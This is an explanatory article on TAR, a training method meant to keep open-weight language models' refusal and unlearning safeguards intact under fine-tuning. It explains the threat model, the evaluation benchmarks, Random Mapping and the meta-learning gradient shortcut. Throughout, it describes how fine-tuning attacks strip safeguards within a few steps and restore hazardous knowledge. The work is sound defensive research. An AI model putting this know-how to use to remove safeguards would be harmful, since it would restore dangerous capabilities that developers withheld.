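# Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR): training open-weight language models to keep their safeguards under fine-tuning

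## The problem TAR addresses and how success is measured

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a method for training a language model so that its safeguards keep working after someone has tried to remove them through further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced TAR for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters.

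A safeguard here is a change to a model's weights meant to stop it from giving harmful knowledge or help. When TAR appeared, the two main kinds were refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge so that the model has little to give even when it does answer. Both offered some protection against people who could only prompt the model, but very little against people who could change its weights.

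### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it predicts the next word of a text. A company that keeps them private lets customers use the model only through an interface it controls, so it can screen questions and answers, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the weights gives up these controls. It can ship filters alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can switch them off. They also note that OpenAI rolled back an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, but has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

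There are good reasons to release weights anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, and safety research that needs access to the weights. "Open weight" is a weaker condition than "open source", which in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) also includes the training data and code. The difference hardly matters here, because an attacker can fine-tune a model without its original training data or code.

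Open-weight models in late 2026 are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of example texts, which are fed to it in batches. For each batch, a program computes a loss and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Each of these updates is a fine-tuning step. The loss usually measures how little probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. People routinely fine-tune models for uses such as legal documents or customer service. An attacker can use the same procedure with text about pathogens,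 or with conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests.

Developers usually add safeguards by fine-tuning, which partly explains why more fine-tuning removes them. Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse but leaves the knowledge it would need to answer in place. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened models' safety training, though less than malicious data did. In a 2024 talk also titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mantas Mazeika, one of TAR's senior authors, said that the safeguards on Meta's Llama 2 stood up well to hostile prompts but could be removed with a couple of steps of fine-tuning. He thought someone had done so within a week of the model's release.

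Unlearning, which targets the knowledge itself, did better against prompts but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning. RMU, an unlearning method from early 2024, disrupts a model's internal activations when the model reads hazardous text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested it with an automated search for prompts that would extract a hazardous answer. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model but still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the model with RMU. Tamirisa and colleagues used biology text to fine-tune a model protected by LLMU, an older unlearning method, and the model regained the lost knowledge in under 20 steps.

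Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) later found the same weakness across leading unlearning methods, reporting in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that fine-tuning could undo them within 16 steps. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with seven methods other than TAR, which lowered its score on hazardous-biology questions from 70% to between 24% and 32%. The most effective tampering attack on each resulting model raised the score back to between 57% and 71%. Sixteen steps is very little training for learning a subject from scratch, so the knowledge had more likely stayed in the weights and the safeguard had only blocked access to it.

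### The threat model and the definition of tamper resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues describe the problem as a two-move contest. The defender applies a safeguard G to a model and releases the resulting weights, θ_G. The attacker, who can change any part of θ_G, downloads it and tries to turn it into a model, θ_G′, that is as unsafe as possible. The defender cannot respond, because nobody can recall a model that is already on other people's computers.

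TAR's threat model assumes that no attacker will use a significant fraction of the compute used to pretrain the model (the long first phase of training on general text), since anyone with that much compute could train a model without safeguards. The paper's example of a reasonable limit is 500 fine-tuning steps. In most of TAR's tests on hazardous knowledge, a step uses 64 passages of text, so 500 steps use 32,000. At a few hundred tokens per passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), that is roughly ten million tokens, whereas pretraining uses trillions. An attacker could therefore use a thousand times as much compute as in the example and still use only about one percent of a pretraining run or less, so the tests cover the low end of what the threat model allows.

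Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a safeguard without changing the weights, are outside TAR's scope. Someone who has downloaded a model can also try them, but TAR has no training objective against them, and its main tests don't measure how well a model resists them. The tests also cover only tampering by fine-tuning, although the definition of a tampering attack includes any direct change to the weights.

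To measure success, the defender chooses a safety metric, a number that is higher for a safer model. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the safety metric of θ_G′, the model after the attack, is high across a broad range of strong attacks. The definition has no threshold for "high" and no list of attacks that make up a broad range, so tamper resistance is a matter of degree. Tamirisa and colleagues treat it that way, and suggest measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks that a safeguard withstands. They used up to 26 attacks for hazardous knowledge and five for refusal. They included some of the 26 because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. This makes the test harder, but it also means that they developed the method knowing some of the attacks they would test it against.

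Measured success also depends heavily on how the results of many attacks are combined. TAR's headline figures are averages over all attacks. A real attacker can try several attacks and needs only one to work, so the worst result is closer to the actual risk. Che and colleagues report the worst case partly for that reason. Tamirisa and colleagues also report each attack separately, and those results deserve at least as much attention as the averages.

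Taken alone, the definition can be satisfied by a useless model. If a defender overwrote the weights with random noise, no attacker could restore the model's knowledge of pathogens without retraining it almost from scratch, but the model would also be unable to write a sentence. Tamirisa and colleagues use this example to justify also requiring a high score on a capabilities metric. They saw a similar result when they adapted SOPHON, a method for image models, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After attacks, the model answered only 28.3% of hazardous-biology questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But it answered only 27.2% of general questions correctly even before any attack, so the biology score alone would have made the safeguard look much better than it was.

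The capability requirement applies to the model as the defender releases it. If an attack also ruins the model's general ability, the authors don't count that against the defense.

### The four measures

TAR has two applications, restricting hazardous knowledge and refusing harmful requests, and each has its own safety metric and its own capabilities metric.

For knowledge, the safety metric comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the benchmark that Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A public list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover prerequisite knowledge, neighbouring topics and components of a larger capability instead. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations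 checked each one, and reviewers removed anything they judged sensitive.

Li and colleagues checked whether such a proxy tracks actual hazardous knowledge by using 122 biosecurity questions they had kept out of the public set because the content was too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for the proxy, though it covers only one domain and one unlearning method. Li and colleagues also say that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to put the pieces together into a weapon, but that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge. For a model with a safeguard, the inference from a low score is the weaker of the two, since critics object that the score can fall while the knowledge remains.

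A model's forget accuracy is the share of WMDP questions in the restricted domain that it answers correctly. Lower accuracy is safer, and TAR's safety metric is the error rate. In the standard procedure, which Li and colleagues used, a program takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability under the model, so the model does not have to write anything. A model that can no longer form sentences still scores about 25% this way.

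The capabilities metric uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out the subjects related to the restricted domain and call the accuracy on the rest "retain accuracy", where higher is better.

For refusal, the safety metric is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfils in a fixed set of test cases from HarmBench, a framework for automated attacks on language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only Meta's own refusal training, had a rate of 14.7% as released and an average of 72.5% after the five fine-tuning attacks. The capabilities metric here is MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations in which another language model grades the answers out of ten. The same model scored 8.1.

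Tamirisa and colleagues used MT-Bench, which requires a model to write, only in their refusal experiments. Their main results on hazardous knowledge therefore include no direct test of whether the model can still hold a conversation. MMLU doesn't fill this gap because it is multiple choice, and a model can lose much of its fluency and still choose the correct answers.

The scores of the model without any added safeguard are the baseline for the knowledge results. The accuracies in the table below are from Tamirisa and colleagues, and the approximate question counts are from *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a later paper on unlearning.

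| Domain | WMDP questions | Forget accuracy without safeguard | Points above chance (25%) | Retain accuracy without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | about 1,270 | 70.5% | 45.5 | 67.3% |
| Chemical security | 408 | 47.8% | 22.8 | 68.2% |
| Cybersecurity | about 1,990 | 46.4% | 21.4 | 68.2% |

A perfect safeguard could lower the biosecurity score by 45.5 points, and an attack could raise it again by as many. That range is about twice as large as in chemistry or cybersecurity, where the model starts less than halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The same gain in points is therefore a larger share of the lost accuracy in those two domains. If an attack raises forget accuracy from 25% to 35%, it recovers 22% of the loss in biosecurity, 44% in chemistry and 47% in cybersecurity.

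The chemistry test is also small. With 408 questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 21% and 29%, so differences of two or three points mean little. TAR's success or failure is clearest in biosecurity, where Che and colleagues measured nearly the same starting score, 70%. Models other than Llama also score low on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues got 42.9% from a 7-billion-parameter model and 45.8% from a 34-billion-parameter model.

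### Training for what happens after training

TAR takes its basic idea from meta-learning. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a loss L(θ) small. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that make L(U(θ)) small, where U stands for some steps of further training on a new task. The usual purpose is quick learning, such as a robot controller that needs only a few trials to cope with a new terrain. Training runs in two nested loops. The inner loop carries out the further training, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights according to how well the model performs afterward. TAR uses the same two loops, but the further training is an attack, and the outer loop looks for starting weights that make the attacker's training work poorly across many different attacks. Peter Henderson and colleagues tried this in 2023 on BERT-style models, an earlier type of language model that does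 not generate text word by word, and Mazeika credits that work as the inspiration for TAR.

The method has two stages. In the first, the defender installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this is Random Mapping, which pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set text (text from the restricted domain) toward fixed random vectors. For refusal, it is the training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already has. In the second stage, the defender repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack of up to 64 steps, computes a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked model, and uses that loss to update the pre-attack weights. Each update also includes a term computed on harmless text to preserve the model's general abilities.

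## Stage one: installing the initial safeguard

TAR's initial safeguard does not have to resist tampering, so the defender can choose among many existing methods. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues mention circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal activations on harmful material no longer resemble the original ones. They also mention constrained gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on text from the restricted domain while limiting the damage elsewhere. For refusal, the defender can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), two standard methods that can train a model to prefer refusing over complying. In their refusal experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues added no new refusal training at this stage and relied on what the model already had. For the knowledge experiments, they designed their own safeguard,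 Random Mapping.

### How Random Mapping works

Random Mapping tries to make a model's internal vectors useless for text from the restricted domain. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and each of the 32 layers reads the vectors and adds something to them. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. At the start, the vector represents only the token itself. In later layers it also carries information from earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. For example, to predict "mitochondrion" after "The powerhouse of the cell is the", the model has to bring the relevant fact into the vector at the last "the".

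The training program assigns each token in a forget-set passage a random vector whose entries come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). It picks the vector using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an input into a number, so a given token always gets the same vector. The program then runs the passage through the model and adjusts the weights so that, in every layer, the residual-stream vector at each position aligns more closely with the random vector for the token there. It also trains the model on the retain set with the ordinary next-token loss, so that the model still predicts harmless text well.

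The paper writes the objective as its Equation 3:

min_θ  E_{x∼D_TR} [ 1 − | h_θ(x) · r(x) / (‖h_θ(x)‖ ‖r(x)‖) | ]  +  L_LM(θ; D_retain)

θ stands for the model's weights, and min_θ means training looks for the weights that make the whole expression smallest. D_TR is the forget-set text, x is a passage from it, and E is the average over such passages. h_θ(x) stands for the residual-stream vectors that the model computes for x, and r(x), which the paper calls rand_hashed(x), stands for the random vectors for the same tokens. The raised dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the double bars give a vector's length, so the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The single bars take the absolute value, which drops any minus sign. The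 last term, L_LM, is the average next-token loss on the retain set, D_retain. The formula shows only one cosine, but the program computes a separate one for each position and layer.

An example with two numbers per vector instead of 4,096 shows how the cosine term works. Suppose a token's random vector is r = (1, 0) and the model's activation there is h = (3, 4), which has length 5. The dot product is 3, the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, and the loss is 0.4. If an update turns the activation to (4, 3), the cosine rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.2. At (5, 0) the loss is zero. Because the term uses the cosine's absolute value, the loss is also zero at (−5, 0), where the activation points directly away from the target. The loss doesn't depend on the activation's length, so it is the same for (30, 40) as for (3, 4).

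In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction the model already uses. The absolute cosine between them is typically about 0.01, so the loss starts close to 1, and training has to turn the activations by nearly 90 degrees.

If training reached a loss of zero on a passage, the direction of each vector would depend only on the token at that position, apart from the choice between the target and its opposite. The last "the" in the sentence about the cell would look like any other "the" in the forget set, and the model would have to predict the next word from the current one alone. Facts about biology depend on combinations of words, so the model could not use them.

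RMU, the earlier unlearning method, also uses a random target. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the activations of all forget-set tokens at one intermediate layer toward the same random vector, which collapses them to a point. Random Mapping gives each distinct token its own target and works on every layer. It also matches only the target's direction, while RMU's target has a fixed length as well.

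Both methods keep their targets fixed during training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested how much this matters, using a related method called RAd on the model Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with one fixed random vector, but the method failed to unlearn when a new random vector was used at each training step. According to the paper, changing targets pull the activations in conflicting directions, so successive updates cancel out. Random Mapping uses a hash to keep each token's vector fixed without storing a list of which vector belongs to which token.

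### The text used for biosecurity

To build the biosecurity forget set, Tamirisa and colleagues used biology-related text from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, rather than WMDP questions or instructions for making weapons. They had another language model, openchat-3.5, label each passage as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 passages labeled as cellular biology went into the forget set. The other 42,426 went into the retain set, together with Magpie-Align, a collection of instructions and answers.

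A drop in WMDP accuracy after Random Mapping therefore means that the effect has spread from general text on cellular biology to multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. Words such as "cell" and "protein" can occur in both the restricted text and the retain text, but the model has to scramble its activations on the first and predict normally on the second. The easiest solution may be for the model to detect the restricted subject and disrupt its processing only then, leaving the underlying knowledge mostly intact. The paper doesn't test this directly, but this would explain why fine-tuning restores the knowledge so easily when Random Mapping is the only protection.

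### What each stage contributes

To separate the effects of the two stages, Tamirisa and colleagues trained one model with only Random Mapping and another with only the simulated attacks of stage two, then ran their suite of fine-tuning attacks on both. The biosecurity results below are percentages from the final version of the paper, posted in February 2025.

| Training | Retain accuracy, pre-attack | Forget accuracy, pre-attack | Average forget accuracy, post-attack |
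|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Stage one only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Stage two only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both stages (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Before any tampering, Random Mapping alone works almost as well as a safeguard can. It removes 43.2 of the 45.5 percentage points that separate the original model's score from chance, leaving it at 27.3%. A model that only guesses on about 1,270 questions will usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%, so 27.3% is barely distinguishable from chance.

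The attacks then restore an average of 34.3 points, about four fifths of what Random Mapping had removed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also give a theoretical reason not to rely on a low score at release. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they proved that removing information from the released model cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery.

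Almost all of the durability comes from stage two. Average post-attack accuracy is 61.6% with Random Mapping alone, 35.5% with stage two alone, and 35.2% with both. A defender who cared only about post-attack accuracy could skip stage one and keep 7.8 more points of retain accuracy.

But the model with stage two alone answers 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly before any attack, which leaves it with about half of the original model's advantage over guessing. Someone who wanted that knowledge could download the model and ask it without any fine-tuning, so the 35.5% in the last column makes this model look safer than it is. With both stages, the released model scores 28.1%, so an attacker would gain very little by asking it directly.

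The starting score is probably high because neither loss term in stage two directly measures what the model knows about the restricted domain at release. Training against attacks lowers the score somewhat as a side effect, from 70.5% to 47.3%, but the defender needs something else to bring it near chance.

In the same row, accuracy falls by 11.8 points after attacks meant to raise it. This is odd, because more training on biology text should not normally make a model worse at biology. The attacks probably damage the model as a whole, and the final version also notes that retain accuracy is low after attack. Some of the resistance reported in the last column may therefore be general breakdown. The same doubt applies to the full TAR model, although its lower starting score hides the drop.

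### The price of Random Mapping

Stage one alone lowers retain accuracy by 7.6 points, and stage two alone lowers it by 4.8. Together they lower it by 12.6, nearly the sum of the two, so most of TAR's loss in retain accuracy comes from the ordinary safeguard installed in stage one.

Other unlearning methods lose much less general knowledge. In the same paper's tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU lowered retain accuracy by 1.5 points and LLMU by 1.8, and their forget accuracies before the attacks were 31.2% and 29.9%. Random Mapping's forget accuracy is a few points closer to chance than either, but it loses four to five times as much general knowledge. Used alone, it is no more durable than they are. After the attacks, forget accuracy averaged 61.6% for Random Mapping, 61.3% for LLMU and 64.9% for RMU.

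The retain term may be part of the reason. Equation 3 only trains the model to keep predicting retain-set text well, whereas RMU also keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to the original model's. Tamirisa and colleagues say that a wide variety of safeguards can serve as stage one, but this ablation does not show how TAR would perform with one that reduces general knowledge less. If RMU worked equally well as a starting point, TAR could keep several more points of general knowledge, though that depends on how the two stages interact.

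### How the explanation changed between versions

The September 2024 version of the paper gave stage one a larger role. It described the initial safeguard as important for strong tamper resistance, and its figures supported that. The model with stage two alone averaged 46.9% after attack and the full TAR model 31.3%, so Random Mapping appeared to add 15.6 points of protection. In the final version the gap is 0.3 points, and the text credits the initial safeguard with keeping pre-attack forget accuracy low. (The sentence actually refers to a low "safety metric", but the paper defines that metric as the error rate, which should be high.)

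At least two things changed in between: the attack suite and the full TAR model. The earlier suite had 28 attacks, most with 1,000 steps and some with 5,000. The final one has 26 attacks of 500 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times and averaged the results. In October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported contamination in the instruction-following part of the retain data in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository, and released a new biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v2, trained on corrected data.

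The two models trained with only one stage have the same pre-attack scores in both versions, to a tenth of a point. This suggests that Tamirisa and colleagues attacked those models again without retraining them. If so, the final table compares a full model trained on clean data with two partial models trained on contaminated data, and a difference of 0.3 points between them means very little. The longer attacks in the earlier suite may also have recovered more knowledge from the model trained with only stage two, so Random Mapping could still help against an attacker who fine-tunes for longer.

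These changes affect the contribution of stage two much less. Adding stage two to Random Mapping lowered average post-attack accuracy by 28.1 points in the September version and by 26.4 points in the final version.

To determine what Random Mapping adds, researchers would need to train all three models on the corrected data and run the same suite of attacks on each, preferably at several attack lengths. The repository includes code for both stages, so others could do this for biosecurity. They could also extend the comparison to cybersecurity, where the Hugging Face user bhrugu has posted what appears to be a model trained with only stage one, *Llama-3-8b-Instruct-Random-Mapped-Cyber*.

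## Stage two: training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

Stage two takes the model that Random Mapping produced and trains it against simulated attacks. The cycle of attack and update repeats 750 times for each hazardous-knowledge domain.

### The objective

Tamirisa and colleagues write the defender's goal as Equation 1:

min_θ  λ_TR · E_{attack∼A_train} [ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ]  +  λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

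θ stands for the weights that the defender will release. A_train is the set of simulated attackers, each with its own training text and learning rate (a number that scales the size of each update). attack(θ) stands for the weights after one of these attackers has fine-tuned the model. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is safe. For hazardous knowledge, this means that the attacked model is very uncertain about the next token. D_TR is the forget-set text used to measure this, and E is the average over attackers. The two λs are fixed numbers that set how much each half of the objective counts.

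The second half, the retain loss, is Equation 2:

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E_{x∼D_retain} [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θG0(x)‖² ]

Here x is a passage of harmless text, and L_LM (the next-token loss) and h_θ(x) (the model's residual-stream vectors) are the same as in Equation 3. θ_G0 is the model at the end of stage one, and h_θG0(x) is that model's vectors for the same passage. The last term, which Random Mapping lacks, is the squared distance between the two sets of vectors, so it grows as the activations on harmless text move away from their earlier values. If an activation moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the term adds 1. If it instead doubles from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the term adds 25, even though the direction has not changed.

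In Equation 1, TAR computes the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked weights and the retain loss on the weights before any attack. The objective doesn't reward general ability after an attack, so a model that breaks down completely under fine-tuning can satisfy both terms. This supports the suspicion that some of TAR's resistance comes from the model breaking down in general.

Equation 1 also averages over the simulated attackers, so a defender can lower the loss a good deal while one attacker in the set still succeeds.

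### One outer step, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the paper turns this objective into a procedure. It first applies the initial safeguard, which gives the weights θ_0. Outer step number i then starts from the current weights, θ_{i−1}, and goes through these operations:

1. The program sets g_TR to zero. This is a list with one entry per weight, in which it will add up gradients of the tamper-resistance loss. (A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction.)
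2. It draws a batch of text, x_TR, from D_TR.
3. It picks an attacker from A_train and fine-tunes a copy of θ_{i−1} with that attacker's settings, for up to 64 steps.
4. It computes the tamper-resistance loss on x_TR using the attacked weights, takes the gradient, and adds 1/K of it to g_TR. As written, the algorithm carries out operations 3 and 4 for K attacks.
5. It draws a batch of harmless text and computes g_retain, the gradient of the retain loss at θ_{i−1}.
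6. It discards the attacked copy and updates the original weights: θ_i = θ_{i−1} − η(λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain), where η is the outer learning rate.

After N outer steps, the defender releases θ_N. The attacker's updates never go into these weights directly and only determine where the program measures the tamper-resistance gradient. The formula in the last operation is plain gradient descent, but in the experiments Tamirisa and colleagues pass the combined gradient to ScheduleFree AdamW, a variant of the optimizer AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

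Tamirisa and colleagues split each forget set, using 80% for the simulated attackers and 20% for the tamper-resistance loss. If both used the same passages, the defender might only learn to counter what an attacker had learned from those passages. The precaution comes from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018), in which a similar training method did worse without properly separated batches.

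Algorithm 1 and Equation 2 give different reference models for the activation term. Equation 2 uses θ_G0, the model after the initial safeguard, while Algorithm 1 uses θ, which it defines as the initial parameters before any safeguard. Both versions remain in the text published at ICLR.

For hazardous knowledge, the choice of reference model matters because Random Mapping lowers retain accuracy. Penalizing distance from the original model would pull activations on harmless text back toward their values before Random Mapping, which might recover some of the lost accuracy, while penalizing distance from the safeguarded model would hold them where stage one left them. The final biosecurity model has lower retain accuracy than either reference model, so this result is not enough to determine which one the program used. In the refusal experiments, which had no new stage-one safeguard, the two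 reference models are the same.

### The first-order shortcut

The hardest quantity to compute is g_TR, because the defender can change only the starting weights, but the loss depends on the weights after the attack. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how a small change in each starting weight carries through every attack step.

Nichol and colleagues give the formula for an attack by plain gradient descent. (They write about learning a new task, but the mathematics is the same.) After k steps it is

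exact gradient = (I − αH_1)(I − αH_2) ⋯ (I − αH_k) · g_k

where g_k is the gradient of the defender's loss at the attacked weights and α is the attacker's learning rate. H_j is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step j, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. I is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each bracket accounts for what one attack step does to a small change in the weights before it.

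Programs can apply these brackets without writing out the Hessians, but they have to work backward through the whole attack, which requires the weights at every step or enough saved information to recompute them. A copy of eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 64 copies would take about 1,000 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on the eight processors that Tamirisa and colleagues used. Nichol and colleagues also consider exact differentiation poorly suited to problems with many steps.

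TAR replaces every bracket with the identity, so it applies g_k, the gradient at the attacked weights, to the starting weights as if it had been computed there. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced this shortcut along with the MAML method. On small image-recognition tasks, the shortcut performed nearly as well as the exact version and ran about a third faster.

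Tamirisa and colleagues describe the same step as a "straight-through estimator". They write the attacked weights as the starting weights plus a displacement, then ignore that the displacement depends on the starting weights. The program therefore needs only the attacked weights, however the attacker arrived at them. Mazeika said in the 2024 talk that the inner attack does not have to be an optimization process, although in TAR it is.

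#### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, x, which starts at 1. The attacker's loss is (x − 3)²/2, which is lowest at x = 3, and the attacker's learning rate is 0.5. Each attack step moves x half the remaining distance to 3, from 1 to 2 and then to 2.5. The defender's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0 and has gradient x.

| Point in the attack | Weight | Defender's loss | Shortcut gradient | Share of a change in the starting weight that remains | Exact gradient |
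|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Average | | 2.5625 | 2.25 | | 0.8125 |

The two gradients differ only because of the fifth column. If the defender lowers the starting weight from 1 to 0.9, the attack visits 1.95 and 2.475 instead of 2 and 2.5. Half of the change remains after one attack step and a quarter after two, because the attacker pulls the weight back toward 3. The exact gradient includes these factors of one half and one quarter. The shortcut replaces both with 1, so its average gradient is 2.25, almost three times the exact 0.8125.

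Both gradients are positive, so both versions correctly lower the starting weight. With an outer learning rate of 0.1 and no retain loss, the shortcut moves the weight to 0.775. If the same attacker then attacks again, the defender's average loss is 2.38 instead of 2.56.

The defender can compensate for the error in size by choosing a different λ_TR or learning rate. However, the error also affects the balance with the retain gradient, which has no such error because it doesn't pass through an attack. The best λ_TR therefore depends partly on how much the shortcut inflates the tamper-resistance gradient, so defenders have to find it by experiment.

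A more serious limitation is that the shortcut gradient does not show whether the defender can weaken an attack or whether the attack will undo everything the defender does. After a longer attack of 64 steps at this rate, the weight ends up at almost exactly 3 from any reasonable starting value. The exact gradient is then practically zero, which correctly indicates that moving the starting weight does no good. The shortcut gradient is still 3, so training would keep pushing the starting weight down without any benefit.

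A real model has billions of weights, and 64 small updates probably move it much less than this example suggests. In most directions, nearly all of a change may then survive the attack, which would make the shortcut much more accurate.

#### When the direction differs

The two gradients can point in opposite directions even in this small example. If the starting weight is −4.5, the attack moves it to −0.75 and then 1.125. These points are on opposite sides of the defender's optimum, so their gradients have opposite signs. The shortcut counts both points equally, which gives an average gradient of about 0.19 and lowers the starting weight further. The exact gradient gives more weight to the earlier point, where more of the defender's change remains, so it is about −0.05 and raises the starting weight.

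Repeated exact updates would therefore settle at a starting weight of −4.2, where the defender's average loss is 0.45. The shortcut settles at −5, where the loss is 0.50. More training cannot remove this gap. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) calls this kind of gap the irreducible bias of first-order MAML. In this example, the shortcut still lowers the loss from 2.56 to 0.50, which is almost all of the possible improvement.

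The weight of −5 also shows why TAR needs an initial safeguard. Training has made the model much safer after an attack, but it has also raised the defender's loss before any attack from 0.5, at the original weight of 1, to 12.5, which makes the unattacked model much less safe.

The shortcut gradient can also point in the wrong direction when the attacker takes very large steps. With a learning rate of 1.5 instead of 0.5, a single step takes the weight from 1 past the attacker's optimum to 4. The shortcut gradient is 4, so the defender lowers the starting weight, which makes the attacker overshoot further and raises the defender's loss. The exact gradient is −2. In a model with one weight, the two gradients have opposite signs whenever the learning rate times the curvature of the attacker's loss is greater than 1.

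With many weights, the shortcut can point in a different direction from the exact gradient even without overshooting. An attack may erase most of a change in one weight and leave a change in another almost intact. The exact gradient shrinks the entry for the first weight and keeps the entry for the second, while the shortcut keeps both at full size. Over many steps, the angle between the two vectors can grow past 90 degrees, and a small update along the shortcut would then raise the loss it was meant to lower.

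*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) bounds the error for attackers that use plain gradient descent. The difference between the two gradients is at most (1 − αM)^(−T) − 1 times the length of the exact gradient, where α is the attacker's learning rate, M is the largest curvature of the attacker's loss and T is the number of attack steps. The bound grows with all three. In the one-weight example, it is 1 after one step and 3 after two, equal to the errors in the table.

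As long as this limit is below 1, the two gradients cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. TAR's simulated attackers use two learning rates for hazardous knowledge, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. For a 64-step attack, the largest curvature would have to stay below about 540 at the lower rate and about 270 at the higher rate. These figures are only rough because the attackers use AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight, and the formula doesn't cover that.

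#### How much earlier successes prove

Results from other fields are mixed. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) derives the error that the shortcut adds and the conditions under which this error does not affect convergence. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) tested a related first-order method, Reptile, on networks that plan delivery routes. Reptile moves the starting weights toward the weights reached after training, and it approximated the second-order gradient poorly in these tests.

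Another difference between TAR and ordinary meta-learning weakens one theoretical argument for the shortcut. Nichol and colleagues expanded the exact gradient and the shortcut's gradient for small learning rates. The exact gradient has two correction terms, which together favour starting weights where a training step on one batch also lowers the loss on another. The shortcut keeps only one of these terms. In ordinary meta-learning the batches are interchangeable, so the two terms are equal on average and the shortcut keeps half the effect.

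In TAR, the same two terms favour weights where the attacker's step would lower the defender's loss, which is what a defender wants. But the attacker and the defender have different losses, so the terms need not be equal, and the shortcut may keep much more or much less than half.

The best evidence that the shortcut is good enough for TAR therefore comes from the training itself. The program runs a new attack at every outer step and measures the actual loss afterward, so if its updates consistently failed to help, the loss would stop falling. With the loss that Tamirisa and colleagues chose for hazardous knowledge, the model eventually withstands the simulated attack throughout its 64 steps. This shows that the shortcut gives a usable direction, but exact differentiation might produce a better model.

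### Making the simulated attacks affordable

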